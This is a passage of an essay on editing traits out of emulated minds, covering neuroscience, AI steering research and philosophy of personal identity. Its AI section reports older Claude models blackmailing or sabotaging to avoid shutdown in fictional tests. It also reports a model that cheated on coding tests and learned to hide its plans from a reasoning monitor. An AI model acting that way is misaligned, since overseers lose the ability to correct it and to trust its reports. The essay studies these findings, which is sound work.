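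Lesions in many different places can precede crime or aggression. This is the most important finding for trait removal, and the dispute doesn't affect it because it comes from looking at the damage and requires no network map. But most people with damage in these places never become criminals. In reactions the Science Media Centre collected in 2017, one scientist pointed out that doctors tend to write up a single case only when they see a link, so the published cases make the connection look stronger than it is.

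A lesion also shows only where damage can release violence, and the source of the violence may be somewhere else. If Martin's anger is ordinary but his self-control is weak, the better edit may be to strengthen his self-control, which would add something to his mind without deleting anything.

The closest thing to a successful trait removal in medicine is a case that Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published in 2003. A 40-year-old schoolteacher began collecting child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on the lower part of his frontal lobe. The urges disappeared after surgeons removed it, but months later both the urges and the tumour returned. The tumour was a foreign growth, however, and most people with such urges don't have one. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* treats the two kinds of case as separate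 conditions. If the trait is lifelong, a surgeon or an operator has nothing foreign to remove.

Stimulating a circuit is more like what an operator would do, since it changes activity without destroying cells. The physiologist José Delgado became famous for stopping a charging bull with a radio signal to an electrode in its brain. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, describes another of his experiments, in which stimulation sent a woman who was calmly playing the guitar into a sudden rage. Critics suspected that the current had simply forced the bull to turn aside. Even on Delgado's account, he had switched behaviour on and off for a few seconds without changing a disposition.

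Surgeons now treat some extremely aggressive patients with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers pulses for years. In *eLife* in 2023, Flavia Venetucci Gouveia and colleagues pooled data on 33 such patients from several hospitals. All had electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that helps control arousal, and 91 percent improved. The study had no placebo group, and the patients' outbursts had little in common with a planned murder. Miller and colleagues note that stimulating the frontal lobes from outside the skull has had only limited success against aggression.

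These results suggest that changing a small part of the brain can sometimes suppress a behaviour that depends on much of the brain, even if the behaviour isn't stored in that part. An operator who found such a target in Martin might make him calm for as long as the edit lasted without changing his hatred of Owen.

### Whether stimulation changes personality

Deep brain stimulation is also the best human test so far of what else changes when someone adjusts a brain circuit, and researchers disagree about the answer. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man left bedridden by Parkinson's disease. Stimulation restored his movement but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. His doctors could find no setting that restored his movement without causing mania. While the stimulator was off and his judgement was intact, he chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric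 hospital.

Some changes are harmless but just as hard to predict. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) describe a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and suddenly developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never meant much to him. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that neuroethicists had relied far too heavily on stories like these. In a review of more than 1,500 articles, they found a growing number of claims about changes to personality or identity, but few studies that had collected evidence from patients. They are probably right that nobody knows how common such changes are. But few teams give patients a full personality assessment before and after surgery, so we would expect little evidence even if changes were frequent. Parkinson's disease, the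 drugs for it, and the experience of suddenly getting better can also alter how a person behaves.

Emulation would settle many such arguments. Operators could run Martin with and without the edit from the same saved moment and compare the two, which no doctor can do with a patient.

### Retraining

Operators could also change what Martin has learned. He might go through therapy, perhaps at high speed, or the software might adjust his synapses directly until he responded differently to provocation. This approach resembles how people normally change, and it doesn't require anyone to find a centre for violence.

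Therapy for offenders has modest results at best. In *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Gabrielle Beaudry and colleagues (2021) pooled 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment in prison, with 9,443 participants in total. Treatment lowered the odds of reoffending by 28 percent. When they left out the smallest studies, which tend to show inflated effects, the reduction shrank to 13 percent and could have been due to chance.

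Results may be worst for the people who worry operators most. Tuck and Glenn (2021), in *Cultivating conscience*, write that there are still no truly effective treatments for antisocial patients. Most therapies try to correct faulty reasoning, but psychopaths often reason very well about hypothetical moral problems. In Tuck and Glenn's view, psychopaths know what is right but lack the feeling that would make it matter to them, so talking is futile until a drug or device can produce that feeling. If so, an operator would first have to make an emulation capable of distress at other people's pain, then give it years of experience in which to learn from that distress.

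That would be more like raising someone than deleting a trait. It might well work better, but the resulting person would have years of new experience and a new emotional life, so it would be hard to call them the same mind with one trait missing.

### Deleting memories

Martin's hatred depends on things he remembers, so an operator might try to make him forget what Owen did. If the operator deleted only the quarrel, Martin wouldn't know why he had lost his money, and he might go looking for the reason. Deleting every memory of Owen would take away much of what Martin remembers of his adult life, including ten years of shared work and the successes he had in it.

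Removing the emotion and leaving the facts might be enough. Merel Kindt and colleagues (2009) taught volunteers to expect an electric shock after certain pictures, then gave them the blood-pressure drug propranolol before reminding them of the lesson. The next day the volunteers still knew which pictures went with the shock but no longer startled at them. Other laboratories have had mixed success repeating this, and a mild fear learned in an afternoon is much simpler than a grudge. Still, the result suggests that what a person knows about an event and how they feel about it are partly separate.

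Erasing memories would do little to change a callous character. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, mostly of two kinds of dementia. People with Alzheimer's disease, which impairs memory early, typically keep their aversion to harming others. People with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which impairs emotion and social conduct early, lose empathy and judge attempted harm more leniently than healthy people do. Moral feeling can evidently survive extensive memory loss, and presumably callousness can too.

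Deleting a memory of violence could make someone more dangerous. A man who once put a friend in hospital may control his temper because he remembers doing it.

### What developers have learned from editing artificial networks

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind systems such as Claude, are the only minds or mindlike systems in which researchers can already change every parameter. They consist of simple units called neurons, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and developers set the strengths of the connections between these units by training the network.

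In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a way to weaken a trait in two small language models. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be good. They averaged the network's internal activity for each set of answers, then subtracted the good average from the evil one. The difference, *v*, is a list of numbers that points from good behaviour towards evil behaviour. To weaken the trait, an operator can replace the running model's internal activity *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. The method also worked for flattery and making up facts.

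The larger *α* was, the less of the trait remained, but the models also did worse on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Chen and colleagues also tried a method they compare to a vaccine. They added the evil vector during training that would otherwise have shifted the model in that direction, then removed the vector afterward. Because the vector already supplied the shift, training did not have to produce it. This protected the model's character with less harm to its abilities. But the method prevents a trait from developing, so it would come too late for someone like Martin.

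An operator could record an emulation when it was calm and again when it was furious, then subtract the first recording from the second in the same way. The difference would contain everything that goes with Martin's fury, including a racing heart and thoughts of Owen, and some of that would be unrelated to being dangerous.

How precisely a trait could be removed depends on how separate a network's functions are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons make sense when examined carefully, and that most researchers' long-held view that networks crammed unrelated concepts into the same neurons was largely mistaken. The textbook example of that view was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*,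 quotes figures from Cammarata's preliminary audit of one open language model. When a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and Cammarata cannot yet explain 2 to 4 percent.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a network, but it doesn't mean a trait has a neuron of its own. Cammarata himself suspects that a word such as "deception" covers many finer parts that people will discover only by looking. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries about combinations of neurons. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks.

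*Neuron Persona Library* also shows that many places can affect a single trait. The experiment pushed each of a language model's 442,368 neurons of one type up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Thousands of neurons could therefore disturb the model's account of itself, just as lesions in many places can disturb a person's conduct.

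### Why retraining can miss the trait

Developers more often correct a model by retraining it than by editing its neurons. In fictional tests, older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage when that would serve their goals or prevent their shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this fault.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI was refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But models trained on cases like the test improved little on separate audits of their conduct. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

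In a different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, with no temptation of its own to resist. Training on these examples matched the best result on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it carried over better to the audits. Teaching reasons seems to have changed something more general than the behaviour in the examples.

Training a model on cases like the test can improve its behavior in those cases without doing enough elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its released models, this way, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. Similarly, an operator who trained Martin not to attack Owen in a hundred simulated offices might find that he was still willing to attack him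 in a car park.

The comparison with emulations is limited, partly because a language model can play many characters. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training may therefore partly change which character the model plays, whereas an emulated brain would normally contain one person. The training method would also be hard to apply to an emulation. It calculates, for every connection at once, which direction of change would improve the result, and this is much harder in a simulation of cells that fire in brief spikes and respond to slow chemical signals. Developers can also discard many failed versions of a model because it has no earlier life to preserve, as an emulated person would.

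Artificial networks should in some ways be easier to change than emulations. Their developers can access every parameter, make unlimited copies and test them with little effort, yet they still find it hard to change a network's character reliably. Operators of emulations should expect at least as much difficulty.

### Testing the result without teaching concealment

Patheos' *Simulated Ethics and Brainmodding* (2012) suggests a way to test a change to an uploaded mind. A volunteer splits into two identical copies, and the operators alter only one. The other shows how the person would have developed without the edit, so any lasting difference between them probably comes from the edit. The post also raises the question of what to do with the unaltered copy afterwards, since merging it into the improved one might amount to killing it.

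A fair test would need many trials. Suppose the original Martin turned violent in 20 percent of provoking situations and the operators hoped to halve that. They would need to test each version in about 200 situations to have a good chance of seeing the difference. If he turned violent in only 2 percent, they would need about 2,300 situations per version.

Another problem with repeating the loop is that some edits will pass by luck. Suppose a version that is still dangerous has a 5 percent chance of passing the test. If the operators tried up to 20 useless edits and stopped when one passed, they would have a 64 percent chance of keeping a useless edit. They could guard against this by holding back a second set of tests and using it only once.

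Operators who could read Martin's thoughts might be tempted to edit him whenever he thought about murder. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, shows what could go wrong. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Like many AI models, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, which let developers monitor it. The reasoning often revealed the plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised such reasoning during training, the model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out. They advise developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

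People learn to avoid thinking of a thing by its name, though an emulation might have less room to hide its intentions in its thoughts than in a written transcript. After enough edits meant to change his thoughts, Martin might never think "I will kill Owen" and still look up where Owen parks. The operators would then have lost their best warning sign. They would do better to use his thoughts only to check whether an edit had worked, not as the edit's target.

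### Traits that also do good

An edit that passed every test and ended Martin's vengefulness might also remove traits that nobody meant to change. The suspicion that feeds his hatred also made him check the accounts. His anger kept him pursuing the money when others would have given up, and he needed some boldness to start a business.

Harris, who objected to the God Machine, makes this point about moral enhancement in general. He argues, in a passage that Douglas quotes, that people could not be virtuous, or have a moral life at all, without the traits that seem to lead to wickedness. Love of family can make a person unfair to everyone else, but a person without it would hardly be better. Douglas adds that the value of a trait depends on the situation. An impulse to violence is useful to someone who sees a stranger being beaten, while strong sympathy for victims can make a judge unfair.

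There is some evidence that even parts of psychopathy can be useful. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) asked biographers and other experts to rate the personalities of US presidents up to George W. Bush. Historians tended to rate presidents higher on leadership and crisis management if they scored high on fearless dominance, a bold and socially confident side of psychopathy. Impulsive antisociality, the reckless and irresponsible side, showed no such link. These are second-hand ratings of 42 unusual men, but they suggest that an operator who removed "psychopathy" as a whole would delete some useful qualities along with the harmful ones.

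Douglas doubts that every bad disposition is entangled in this way. Xenophobia, for example, may do no good in normal circumstances. For dispositions that are entangled, he agrees that changes need to be fine-tuned to each person and that present methods are too imprecise to do this reliably. But doctors routinely use imprecise treatments, and he sees the danger as a reason for caution and better tools.

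However, the ideal fine-tuning would weaken Martin's anger when he was planning a murder and leave it alone when he was defending a stranger. Something inside him would have to tell these situations apart every time, for the rest of his life, so the edit would amount to a small God Machine running in his head.

The people who choose the edits may also mistake a virtue for a fault. Delgado hoped that brain stimulation would produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Douglas recounts that within months other scientists were recommending it as a way to quell civil rights riots, and that doctors later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality. Someone who benefits from an injustice can mistake anger at it for hostility. Even a patient who consented to an edit would have to rely on somebody's judgement of which anger is healthy.

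### How strong the change should be

Operators could choose how strong to make the change, as with *α* in the persona vectors. With a stronger change, the remaining risk would probably fall steeply at first and then level off. Martin's character might move away from the original slowly at first and then faster, as the change spread from his temper to everything that depends on it.

The table uses invented numbers. Martin has a 20 percent chance of killing someone in the next ten years if he is neither edited nor restrained, and each step in the strength of the edit halves that chance. Distance measures how much the edit changes his character, from 0 for no change to 100 for someone his friends would not recognise. Somebody has to decide how much change of character to accept for a given gain in safety. Here one percentage point of risk counts as much as 4 points of distance, so the total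 is four times the remaining risk plus the distance. The last two columns add an overseer that stops 80 or 95 percent of his attempts. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Strength of edit | Risk without restraint | Distance from original | Total cost, no restraint | Total cost, 80% stopped | Total cost, 95% stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 80 | 16 | **4** |
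| 1 | 10% | 4 | 44 | **12** | 6 |
| 2 | 5% | 16 | **36** | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 36 | 46 | 38 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 64 | 69 | 65 | 64.25 |

With no restraint, a moderate edit is best, because going from strength 2 to strength 3 would cut the risk by 2.5 points, which is worth 10 points of distance, but would add 20. An overseer that stops 80 percent of attempts makes every reduction in risk worth a fifth as much, so the mildest edit becomes best. If the overseer stops 95 percent, the operators should leave Martin's mind unedited. The strongest edit is never the best choice, even though it always leaves the least risk.

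The exact answers depend on the invented numbers, especially the weight of 4, which Owen would presumably set much higher than Martin would. But restraint favours a weaker edit at any weight, because it reduces the benefit of altering him and leaves the downside unchanged.

Real curves might be less regular. A weak edit could raise the risk. If it made Martin less impulsive without changing his grudge, he might wait for a better chance to kill. The distance could also jump if a small change removed the affection that held his friendships together. Operators would have to measure both curves for each person, with a new set of trials at each strength of edit.

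The calculation also assumes that the overseer keeps working. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of failing permanently without anybody noticing. Over ten years, an overseer that would otherwise stop 95 percent of Martin's attempts would stop only about 90 percent on average. The calculation would then give about 8 both for leaving him unaltered and for giving him the mildest edit, so the operators would have no clear reason to prefer either.

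## Philosophical accounts of whether the altered person is the same

The distance score in the last table measures how far an edit moves Martin's character, but it doesn't show whether the edited man is still Martin. That depends on what makes anyone the same person over time, which philosophers have argued about since the seventeenth century. They also disagree about whether even an unedited emulation of Martin would be Martin.

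### Whether an emulation is the original person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that works much like a destructive brain scan. It records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and radios the recording to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact copy from new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button to start the scan and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people think the traveller has made a quick journey, while others think he is dead and a replica has taken over his life.

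People who think an uploaded person has died often hold some form of the bodily view. One version holds that a person lasts only as long as enough of their brain survives as the brain of a living person. Another, called animalism, holds that a person lasts as long as one continuous biological life does (Wagner, 2022, *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*). On either version, someone whose brain has been sliced up is dead, however good the emulation is.

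On the psychological view, a person survives as long as their memories, intentions and character carry over in the right way. The strictest version requires the normal cause, a living brain, and so also rules out uploading. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, so under them a faithful emulation would be the original person. Parfit defends the wider versions with an analogy to artificial eyes. If such eyes gave a blind woman the same visual experiences as before, caused by the things in front of her, it would hardly matter whether anyone called it seeing.

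Software is a problem for the psychological view because an operator can start the same file twice. Both emulations would remember Martin's childhood, and neither would have the better claim to be him. They can't both be him, because then they would be the same person, and they are two people. Parfit's version of the view therefore adds the condition that nobody else is psychologically continuous with the original. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that a successful upload would stop being Martin if a technician started a second one.

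There may also be a fact about identity that nobody has discovered yet. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent draws an analogy with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, people could reasonably think that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. Geneticists then found a further fact that many people care about. A future theory of consciousness might similarly show that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on an ordinary computer is never the person it came from. Kent doesn't predict either discovery, and no current evidence points to one.

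Opinion is divided even among people who hope for revival. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival by future technology. They asked whether an optimal emulation would count as revival for the respondent, or for someone they knew who had signed up for preservation. Of the 22 respondents, 13 mostly or fully expected that it would, 3 leaned that way, 1 was unsure, and 5 leaned against it or rejected it.

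The sample is tiny, and it is probably skewed because the researchers found people through a conference and their own contacts. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about the teletransporter, in which 40.1 percent thought the traveller would die, 35.2 percent thought he would survive, and most of the others were undecided or thought there was no fact of the matter. Asking an emulation wouldn't settle whether the original person had survived. As one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would be enthusiastic either way.

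Whether the emulation is the same person as the biological Martin matters less for trait removal than it might seem. Even if Martin died in the scanner and the emulation is somebody else, the operators' edits could still either kill that new person or leave him alive. The bodily view gives little guidance on which would happen, because an emulation has no biological body. Treating the hardware as its body would imply that moving the emulation to a new computer for routine maintenance kills it.

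Wagner doubts that imaginary cases such as teletransporters show anything about real people. The concept of a person developed in a world where nobody splits in two, so reactions to such cases may be reactions to a different kind of being. This seems a fair warning about using such cases to decide how to treat hospital patients. Emulations really could split, but by the same reasoning our present intuitions would be a poor guide to them, and people who lived alongside emulations might develop a different concept of a person.

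### Counting psychological connections

Parfit gives the most exact account of the psychological view. He starts with direct connections between a person at two times. A memory connects someone to the experience they remember, an act connects them to the earlier intention to do it, and a belief, desire or character trait connects them to their earlier self if it persists. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct connections and comes in degrees. It is strong if there are at least half as many direct connections over a day as hold, over every day, "in the lives of nearly every actual person". Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

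The chains are necessary because connectedness fades over time. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being six, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, and was strongly connected then to herself the day before, and so on back to childhood. Identity can't fade this way. If the woman of eighty is the same person as the woman of forty, who is the same person as the girl of six, then the woman of eighty is that girl. Parfit therefore bases the criterion of identity on continuity, provided it has the right kind of cause and no one else is also continuous with the earlier person.

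This is easier to apply to trait removal in a simpler hypothetical case than Martin's. Victor, also an emulation, enjoys hurting people, and the operators want to make him kind. In this example, 100 direct connections normally hold from one day to the next. The real number would be in the thousands, and nobody knows how to count them, but the percentages work the same way.

If the operators remove 5 percent of Victor's connections in a day, 95 percent remain. He is still strongly connected to himself the day before, so he has survived and become kinder. But cruelty may have shaped his jokes, friendships and plans, and the operators might have to remove 60 percent of his connections to make him kind. If they do this in one day, 40 percent remain. That is less than half the normal number, so the chain breaks and, on the psychological view, the kind man is a new person.

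Now suppose the operators remove the same 60 percent at two percentage points a day for 30 days, and replace each cruel feature with a kinder one. Each evening, 98 percent of the connections with the day before still hold. The chain never breaks, so the man at the end is Victor, although he shares only 40 percent of the connections with the man he was at the start, the same share that the sudden edit left.

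The chain depends on the replacements, because Parfit's threshold is half the number of day-to-day connections in a normal life, not half the number the person had the day before. If the operators only deleted features, Victor would have 50 connections on the 25th day and 48 on the 26th, when the chain would break.

| Edit, with each removed feature replaced | Fewest connections over any one day | Continuity | Left of the original at the end |
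| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% in one day | 95 | Holds | 95% |
| 60% in one day | 40 | Breaks | 40% |
| 30% a day for two days | 70 | Holds | 40% |
| 2 points a day for 30 days | 98 | Holds | 40% |
| 50% a day for two days | 50 | Holds | 0% |

In the last row, nothing of the original Victor remains by the second evening, but the chain is unbroken. A stricter threshold would only slow the replacement. If strong connectedness required 90 percent, the operators could replace everything in ten days. Parfit admits that nobody can plausibly give a precise definition of how much connectedness is enough, so the one-half threshold is better read as a workable suggestion than as a fact about when people die.

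### Whether slowness should matter

It seems odd that Victor's survival should depend on the operators' timetable if the result is the same either way. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, make a similar point about uploading. Many people think they would survive if tiny devices replaced their neurons one at a time, but would die if a machine scanned and destroyed their brain and then built the same artificial brain from the data. Wiley and Koene imagine an intermediate case in which devices replace all the neurons at once. This differs from gradual replacement only in pace, and it has the same physical result as scanning. They conclude that all three procedures must have the same effect on identity.

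In their case the person's psychology stays the same throughout, so the argument doesn't apply directly to an edit that changes it. A slow edit of Victor also wouldn't produce quite the same man as a sudden one. If slowness matters, it is probably because he would have lived through the month, would remember the first morning when someone else's pain bothered him, and could have objected or talked to his wife about it.

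The pace therefore has to be slow for Victor. If the operators paused him for a month and made thirty small edits without running him in between, he would wake up to a single change of 60 percent. If he ran at a hundred times normal speed, he would live through the thirty days in just over seven hours, so a change that felt gradual to him would look sudden to his family.

Parfit also argues that people should want more than an unbroken chain. Suppose that from now on you could remember only the previous day. Your memories would overlap from each day to the next, so there would be continuity, but you would have lost your past. You could also gradually stop loving everyone you now love without any break in continuity, and most people would hate that. Parfit thinks that connectedness and continuity both matter and knows of no argument that either matters more. If he is right, the slow edit is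 better than the sudden one because it preserves continuity, but it is just as bad for connectedness.

Victor's connections to his past self would also weaken over time if nobody edited him. Parfit imagines immortal people whose memories and characters change so gradually that direct connections last about five hundred years. Their lives would be unbroken, but they might reasonably think of their distant pasts as belonging to earlier selves. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would live five hundred years in five calendar years. An edit that removed 5 percent of Victor's connections could easily change him less than a decade of ordinary living at that speed would.

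People who think psychological continuity must have its normal causes would say that the pace of change doesn't matter. On this strict version, a radical and unwanted change of character breaks continuity if it comes from direct tampering with the brain. Anyone who holds this view already denies that an emulation is the original person, but they could still adapt the view to software by treating an emulation's own learning as the normal cause of change and an operator's edits as abnormal. Victor would then not survive a radical edit he didn't want, but might survive the same edit if he had asked for it.

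### Whether character counts for more than memory

Simply counting psychological connections gives a memory of breakfast as much weight as a lifelong trait. Parfit writes that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. He also sets aside connections that everyone shares, such as knowing how to swim, when he asks how much of one particular person remains in another.

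Suppose five of Victor's 100 connections are moral traits and the edit removes all five. If each moral trait counts as much as *w* ordinary connections, the share that remains is 95 / (95 + 5*w*). With equal weights, that is 95 percent. If a moral trait counts ten times as much, it is 66 percent, and at nineteen times it is exactly half. At any greater weight, less than half remains and the edit breaks the chain, even though Victor keeps all his memories.

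A weight of nineteen is not absurd, since many people would give up their memories of nineteen ordinary lunches to keep their sense of humour. If moral traits carry that much weight, removing Victor's cruelty could end him even if nothing else about him changed. Measuring Victor more carefully wouldn't settle the right weight, because the disagreement is about what matters in a person.

The weighted count also gives the same result in both directions, so if making a kind man cruel would end him, making a cruel man kind would too. Someone who thinks only the first change ends a person must be judging by something other than how much of the person carries over.

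### Whether Victor should fear the kind man's pain

Victor could also ask what he should expect. Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, imagines that someone has you in his power and tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. The captor then adds, one at a time, that by then you will have forgotten the warning, that you will have lost all your memories, that you will have false memories instead, and that these will come from another living person's brain. None of this is comforting, because people can be in agony after losing their memory or going mad. In a more detailed series of cases, Williams adds changes of character and thinks the fear remains.

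On this test Victor clearly survives. Suppose the operators tell him they will make him kind at noon and that the kind man will be in terrible pain at one o'clock. It would be strange for Victor not to fear that pain just because the man who feels it will be kinder. He would lose one trait, whereas the people in Williams's cases lose their entire past.

Williams doesn't regard the argument as conclusive, because the same paper has a story that supports the opposite conclusion. A machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Beforehand, each chooses, on selfish grounds, which body should get $100,000 and which should be tortured. If A chooses the money for B's body and the experimenter agrees, the person in that body will remember making the choice and be delighted with it, which suggests that A has moved into B's body. But the torture story describes what happens to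 one of the two people in the exchange, and Williams admits that he isn't clear which option would be wise. For Victor, the two stories lead to the same conclusion, because the kind man would have his memories as well as whatever serves as his body.

The stories matter more for a deeper edit. Parfit imagines a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which would replace a little of Parfit with a little of Napoleon. The first two would make him more bad-tempered and stop him from being upset when he sees people killed. No single switch seems able to end his life, so he would apparently survive all of them and become Napoleon in everything but body. Parfit answers by comparing a person to a heap of sand. Removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap, but partway through, the question "Is it still a heap?" has no answer. Partway through the switches, "Will it be me?" may have no answer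 either.

Williams had already objected to this kind of answer. If someone tells you that it is undecidable whether you will be the person in pain, Williams argued, you can't use the information. You can't half expect the pain, because whoever feels it will feel all of it. Parfit concedes that his answer is very hard to believe. Victor would have survived the 60 percent edit according to Williams's torture argument, but on Parfit's view there might be no answer to whether he did.

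Williams's torture argument also depends on something that persists through the change, which for him is a body. If the operators edited Victor while he was running, his stream of experience might continue. If they stopped him, wrote a new file and started it on another computer, only information would pass through the change. It is hard to believe that only one of these methods kills Victor, since the kind man could be exactly the same in both cases. Still, anyone who applies the torture argument to software has to deal with the difference between them.

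Victor might have another reason to be afraid. Williams points out that many people are appalled by the thought of becoming contentedly insane, even though they would be happy at the time. Similarly, Victor may dread becoming kind even if he knows that he will survive and be glad of it.

### Whether the change fits his life story

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that philosophers have focused too much on whether a person at one time is the same as a person at another. She asks instead what makes an action, experience or trait part of someone's life. She answers that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as an unfolding story. They rarely tell this story aloud, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must fit the facts. The story of someone who thinks he is Napoleon does not fit the facts.

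The kind man might be able to tell a coherent story of his life. He could say that he used to enjoy hurting people, that this ended his marriage, and that he asked the operators to change him. People tell similar stories about religious conversion or giving up drink. The cruelty is part of his life as something he did and now regrets, and the edit is another event in that life.

It would be different if the operators had changed him overnight without asking. He would remember laughing at a man he had injured but not understand what had been funny. He might feel that he had somebody else's memories. If the operators also hid the edit, he would probably invent a false explanation, such as that he had gradually softened with age. The God Machine's would-be killers are in much the same position when they credit their moral education for their change of mind.

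On Schechtman's view, how Victor changes and what he knows about it matter more than how many connections remain. That seems right about what it would be like to be him. But the view is better at explaining what makes an edit harmful than at showing when someone has died. It would be a poor test of survival because a fluent storyteller would survive edits that a confused or inarticulate man would not. A month of supportive conversation might also give the kind man a good story that he lacked on the first morning, and it would be strange if that brought Victor back to life.

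### Whether he wanted to be cruel

Harry Frankfurt distinguished between the desires people have and the desires they want to have. His 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stop instead. Because he identifies with that desire, the craving feels like an outside force even though it is in his own head. The other addict's craving is really his own, since he is delighted with it and would try to renew it if it faded.

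By this test, the answer depends on how Victor regards his own cruelty. If his pleasure in hurting people disgusts him, trait removal takes away something he never accepted as his own, and the kind man is closer to the person Victor was trying to be. If he approves of his cruelty and thinks kindness is for fools, the same edit removes part of what he stands for. Frankfurt also describes an addict who doesn't care which of his conflicting desires he acts on. If Victor were like that, the edit would remove a habit he had never taken a position on.

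Frankfurt was explaining freedom and what makes a desire someone's own, so he could agree that both Victors survive in the numerical sense. But his view is awkward for anyone planning to remove traits, because the people who endorse their cruelty, and so may be the most dangerous, would lose the most of themselves.

An operator could also change what Victor endorses. After a thorough edit, he would be kind and wholeheartedly glad of it, so he would pass Frankfurt's test as easily as the cruel Victor did. The test shows that each man endorses his own desires, but it doesn't show whose endorsement should count. A person's higher-order desires also may not always reflect who they are. For example, a man raised to despise weakness may wish he were crueller, even though his occasional pity is the best thing about him.

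### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit thinks people care about the wrong thing when they ask whether they will survive. He imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, and both of the people who wake up have his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, because people can live with half a brain. It seems absurd that he should die because the second one worked too. He can't be only one of the two, since nothing favours either, and he can't be both, since they are two people. Parfit thinks the best description is that neither is him, but that he has lost nothing worth worrying about.

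If that is right, what matters is that someone in the future will be psychologically connected to and continuous with you, whatever the cause and whether or not that person counts as you. For Victor, the useful question is how good or bad his relation to the kind man would be. Parfit says this depends on how closely connected they are and on what Victor thinks of the features he would gain and lose. Parfit imagines hypnosis removing his own untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would lose much of the connectedness but would think the gains outweighed the loss.

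If Victor were ashamed of his cruelty, he could see its removal as better than staying as he was, but if he were proud of it, he might think removal nearly as bad as dying. Parfit's and Frankfurt's accounts therefore give similar results here, although Parfit's also counts what the edit does to the rest of Victor's mind. Both leave out his possible victims, who may reasonably care more about the cruelty than about what he thinks of it.

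### Ideals that a person calls essential

Some people say in advance which change would end them. Parfit's example is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

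Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly feel bound by her promise, because the man who could have released her from it is gone. But Tobia (2015) points out in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* that Parfit doesn't claim the young nobleman and the old one are numerically different people. Parfit suggests talking about successive selves within one life, much as historians divide a nation's past into periods. According to Tobia, Schechtman doesn't share the intuition that the nobleman becomes someone else.

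Victor could likewise declare that contempt for weakness is essential to him and that his wife should treat a kind man who takes his place as an impostor. Saying so wouldn't make it true. If the middle-aged Russian had a toothache, it would be hard to deny that the young man could expect to feel that pain, whatever he had declared. But if Victor meant it, the operators would know that he regarded the treatment as close to death. If the treatment was compulsory, he would also have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

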